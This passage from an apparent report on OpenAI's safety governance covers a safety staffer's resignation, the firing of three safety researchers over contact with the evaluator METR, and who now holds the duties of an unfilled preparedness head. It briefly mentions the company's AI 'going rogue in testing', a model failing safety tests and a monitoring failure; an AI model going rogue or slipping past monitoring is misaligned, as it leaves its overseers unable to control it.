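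David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned a few weeks after Christiano's appointment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him praising his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. He cited the rush between launches and OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in testing.

Robinson proposed borrowing slow, careful planning from nuclear power, along with several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

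The safeguards OpenAI described in November resemble the first proposal, but there is less sign of the second. OpenAI mostly kept to a fast schedule. In the 30 days from 7 October, it updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna, published a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra and introduced GPT-6 Cyber. In the week Robinson resigned, however, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests.

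On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety objections or speaking out.

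The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. It would help to know what information the researchers shared, whether their managers had approved similar exchanges before, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules, but OpenAI has not made this public.

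Whatever the answer, the dismissals could make the embedded assessments less effective, because METR and Apollo will rely partly on employees to tell them where to look. Less than six weeks before OpenAI announced the assessments, those employees saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved talking to METR.

### Who now performs the six duties

Nobody is publicly known to have the first advertised duty, owning the preparedness strategy from end to end. Saachi Jain comes closest, since the research leaders for the three Tracked Categories reported to her in August. But OpenAI did not name those leaders, and Jain also ran the rest of Safety Systems.

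The subject leaders presumably direct the second duty, developing capability evaluations. That work continues, since OpenAI still publishes test results in its system cards. It is unclear who decides that a test has become too easy, or insists on a slower deep dive when a launch is close. The embedded assessors don't make these decisions, because they are studying alignment and monitoring rather than how good models are at hacking or biology.

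The third duty, overseeing the design of safeguards, must now involve many people. The November account covers network security, model training, automated classifiers and investigations of customers' accounts. The advertised head would have made sure these all matched the threat models. OpenAI included part of that task in the threat modeler job it advertised, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has been hired.

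The Safety Advisory Group does much of the fourth duty, interpreting results for launch decisions, though leadership still makes the final decision under the 2025 framework. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that bad results can reach the people who decide, but OpenAI has not disclosed who argued for cancelling it. The duty also included making sure results informed safety cases. According to the Preparedness team's advertisement, a researcher on the safety of self-improvement was to maintain one such case, but it is not known who is responsible for the others.

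OpenAI is revising the framework, the fifth duty, but has not named the person in charge. Senior leaders are involved in setting the new rules. Altman and Greg Brockman put their names to the November proposal for common limits, and Pachocki publicly explained the monitoring failure that contributed to the rewrite. Under the existing framework, the Safety Advisory Group would review the changes before leadership approved them.

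Mia Glaese, whose job combines research and safety, seems best placed to perform the sixth duty, getting departments to work together on preparedness. That duty also included working with outside partners. Transluce will take any disagreement first to an unnamed contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI had kept the job it advertised, that contact might well have been the Head of Preparedness.
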